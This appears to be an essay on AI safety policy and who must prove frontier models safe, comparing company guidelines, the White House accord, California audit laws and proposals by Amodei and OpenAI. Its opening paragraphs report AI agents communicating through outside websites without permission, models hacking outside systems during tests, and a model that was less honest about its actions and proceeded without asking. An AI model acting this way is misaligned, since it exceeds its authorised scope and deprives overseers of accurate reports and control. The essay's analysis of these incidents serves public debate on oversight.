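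Other cases came out over the following weeks. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites to communicate without permission and had turned a German site into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about the German site for weeks and kept quiet. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had hacked outside systems during tests.

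OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then added tests and monitoring before restoring it. In September the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

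These events are good evidence that agents can exceed their authorised scope, and that developers' tests do not reliably predict when they will. They also undermine the argument that a system needs human-like ambitions to do harm. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to potentially unsafe outside tools just to get on with a task, which is the sort of behaviour the warning predicts.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, in which their developers had given them hacking tasks. People found the intrusions and stopped them. Nobody has observed an AI system that people could not switch off, and a sceptic can attribute the incidents to badly secured software. In Carlsmith's calculation, the incidents bear most directly on the third step, how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways.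 Someone who doubled the probability of that step from 40% to 80% would raise the total from about 5% to about 10%. The later steps would remain as uncertain as before.

The incidents matter more for deciding who should bear the burden of proof. Outsiders could not have discovered most of what happened without the companies' records, and the companies did not always volunteer them. This is a strong reason to require disclosure, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

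### Who has to prove what now?

| Arrangement | What a company must show | Who judges | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines (September 2026) | That a reinforcement learning run is acceptably safe | Senior OpenAI staff | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | That it has internal controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |
| California's audit laws (September 2026) | Evidence that outside evaluators can check | Independent evaluators | State law |
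| Amodei's proposal (November 2026) | That safeguards keep pace with capabilities | Government agencies or licensed testers | Would need an act of Congress |
| OpenAI's proposal (November 2026) | That safeguards are sufficient before each threshold | Not settled | Not settled |

In a September statement, OpenAI said companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under its guidelines, one employee writes the safety case, and another looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, that each senior reviewer can veto the run and that auditors should get enough access to check the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By 18 November,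 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage.

This reverses the burden of proof and makes a halt the default, and OpenAI has applied something like it. In August it held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, and it restarted the run on 28 August. But the company both supplies the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its own safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. Drug companies cannot approve their own drugs, and an AI company in a race has a strong motive to accept its own safety case.

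President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It adds an outside auditor, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company's retreat from a voluntary promise is enough to put the public at risk.

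State and European laws do more to make AI developers disclose their safety practices than to make them prove their systems are safe. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it meets that act and the European Union's code of practice. Druzin and colleagues complained that the EU's AI Act does not address the risk of extinction, but the code, completed in 2025, names loss of control as a risk that developers of the most capable models must assess. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Auditors also need a standard for judging a company's evidence, and someone needs the power to stop a company that fails.

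Both leading companies say they want some form of that power to exist. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. On 30 November Amodei proposed that developers assess risks before training as well as before release, and that the government be able to block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

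The gap between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how much competition weakens voluntary caution. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But the company had gone public that month, and the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that it had also just released two new frontier models.

Congress has passed none of this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but that the Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, may revive it over the president's objections. For now, no federal law requires a developer to show that a frontier model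 is safe before training it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, which would leave developers no burden of proof they could meet. Amodei replied to such demands that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. Casar and Sanders could answer part of this objection by having the ban end if someone produced a convincing safety case. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, so under his own plan Congress would have to decide how small a risk developers must show.
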